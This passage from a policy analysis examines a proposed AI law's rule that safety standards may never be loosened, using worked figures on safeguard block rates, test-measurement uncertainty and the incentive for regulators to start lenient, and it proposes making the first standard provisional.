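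The regulator would also have to tighten the requirement with each generation of models to hold the margin steady, because attackers who get past a safeguard are more likely to succeed with a better model. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and 1 in 100 of the attackers who get through succeeds in building one. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 get through and one succeeds. If a better model raises the success rate to 5 in 100, the same safeguard allows five successes. To bring that back to one, the safeguard would have to block 99.8 per cent of attempts.

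It would first have to measure the margin, which is the weakest part of the rule. If 10 of 1,000 test attacks get through, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, so a new standard that let through 50 per cent more attacks could easily pass as equal to the old one. Testers also change their methods between cycles, so two results may not be comparable. For loss of control, there is no agreed unit for stating a margin.

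If the margin is vague, a regulator that wants to help the industry can declare that a weaker requirement protects just as well, and a campaign group can sue over any change that lacks perfect evidence. ARI could reduce both kinds of abuse by having the regulator publish, with each standard, the tests and the score that define its margin. Before changing a test, the regulator would run the old and new versions on the same models. This would work for misuse and security against theft, but less well for newer dangers.

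The other problem is that a regulator that cannot loosen a standard later may start with a lenient one. For example, it might have to choose between a lenient first standard and a strict one that costs the industry an extra 100 million dollars a year. The strict standard is equally likely to prevent 300 million dollars of harm a year or only 10 million, and the regulator will learn which after two years. If it starts with the lenient standard, it can tighten it then.

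If the danger is large, starting strict gains 200 million dollars a year over starting lenient for the first two years, or 400 million in total. If the danger is small, starting strict loses 90 million a year until the regulator relaxes the standard. If the regulator can relax it after two years, the loss is 180 million and the average result is a gain of 110 million, so the regulator should start strict. Under the non-regression rule, the regulator couldn't relax the standard, because doing so would give up a little protection. The loss would then be 810 million over the nine years before ARI's law expires, and the average result would be a loss of 205 million, so the regulator should start lenient on the same evidence.

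The example exaggerates the problem if the strict requirement turns out to add nothing, because dropping it would then leave the margin unchanged. ARI's nine-year limit also keeps a mistake from becoming permanent, and Congress could correct one sooner. But evidence is scarcest in the early years of AI regulation, so that is when a cautious official has the most reason to avoid a commitment that can't be undone.

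A law could keep most of the rule's benefit by making the first standard provisional. The regulator could lower it once, within two or three years, if it published the evidence and an independent scientific panel agreed that the lost protection was trivial. After that, the margin could only stay level or rise. The law would have to exclude competition as a ground for relief, so a developer could ask for relief because a safeguard did almost nothing, but not because a rival did not use it.
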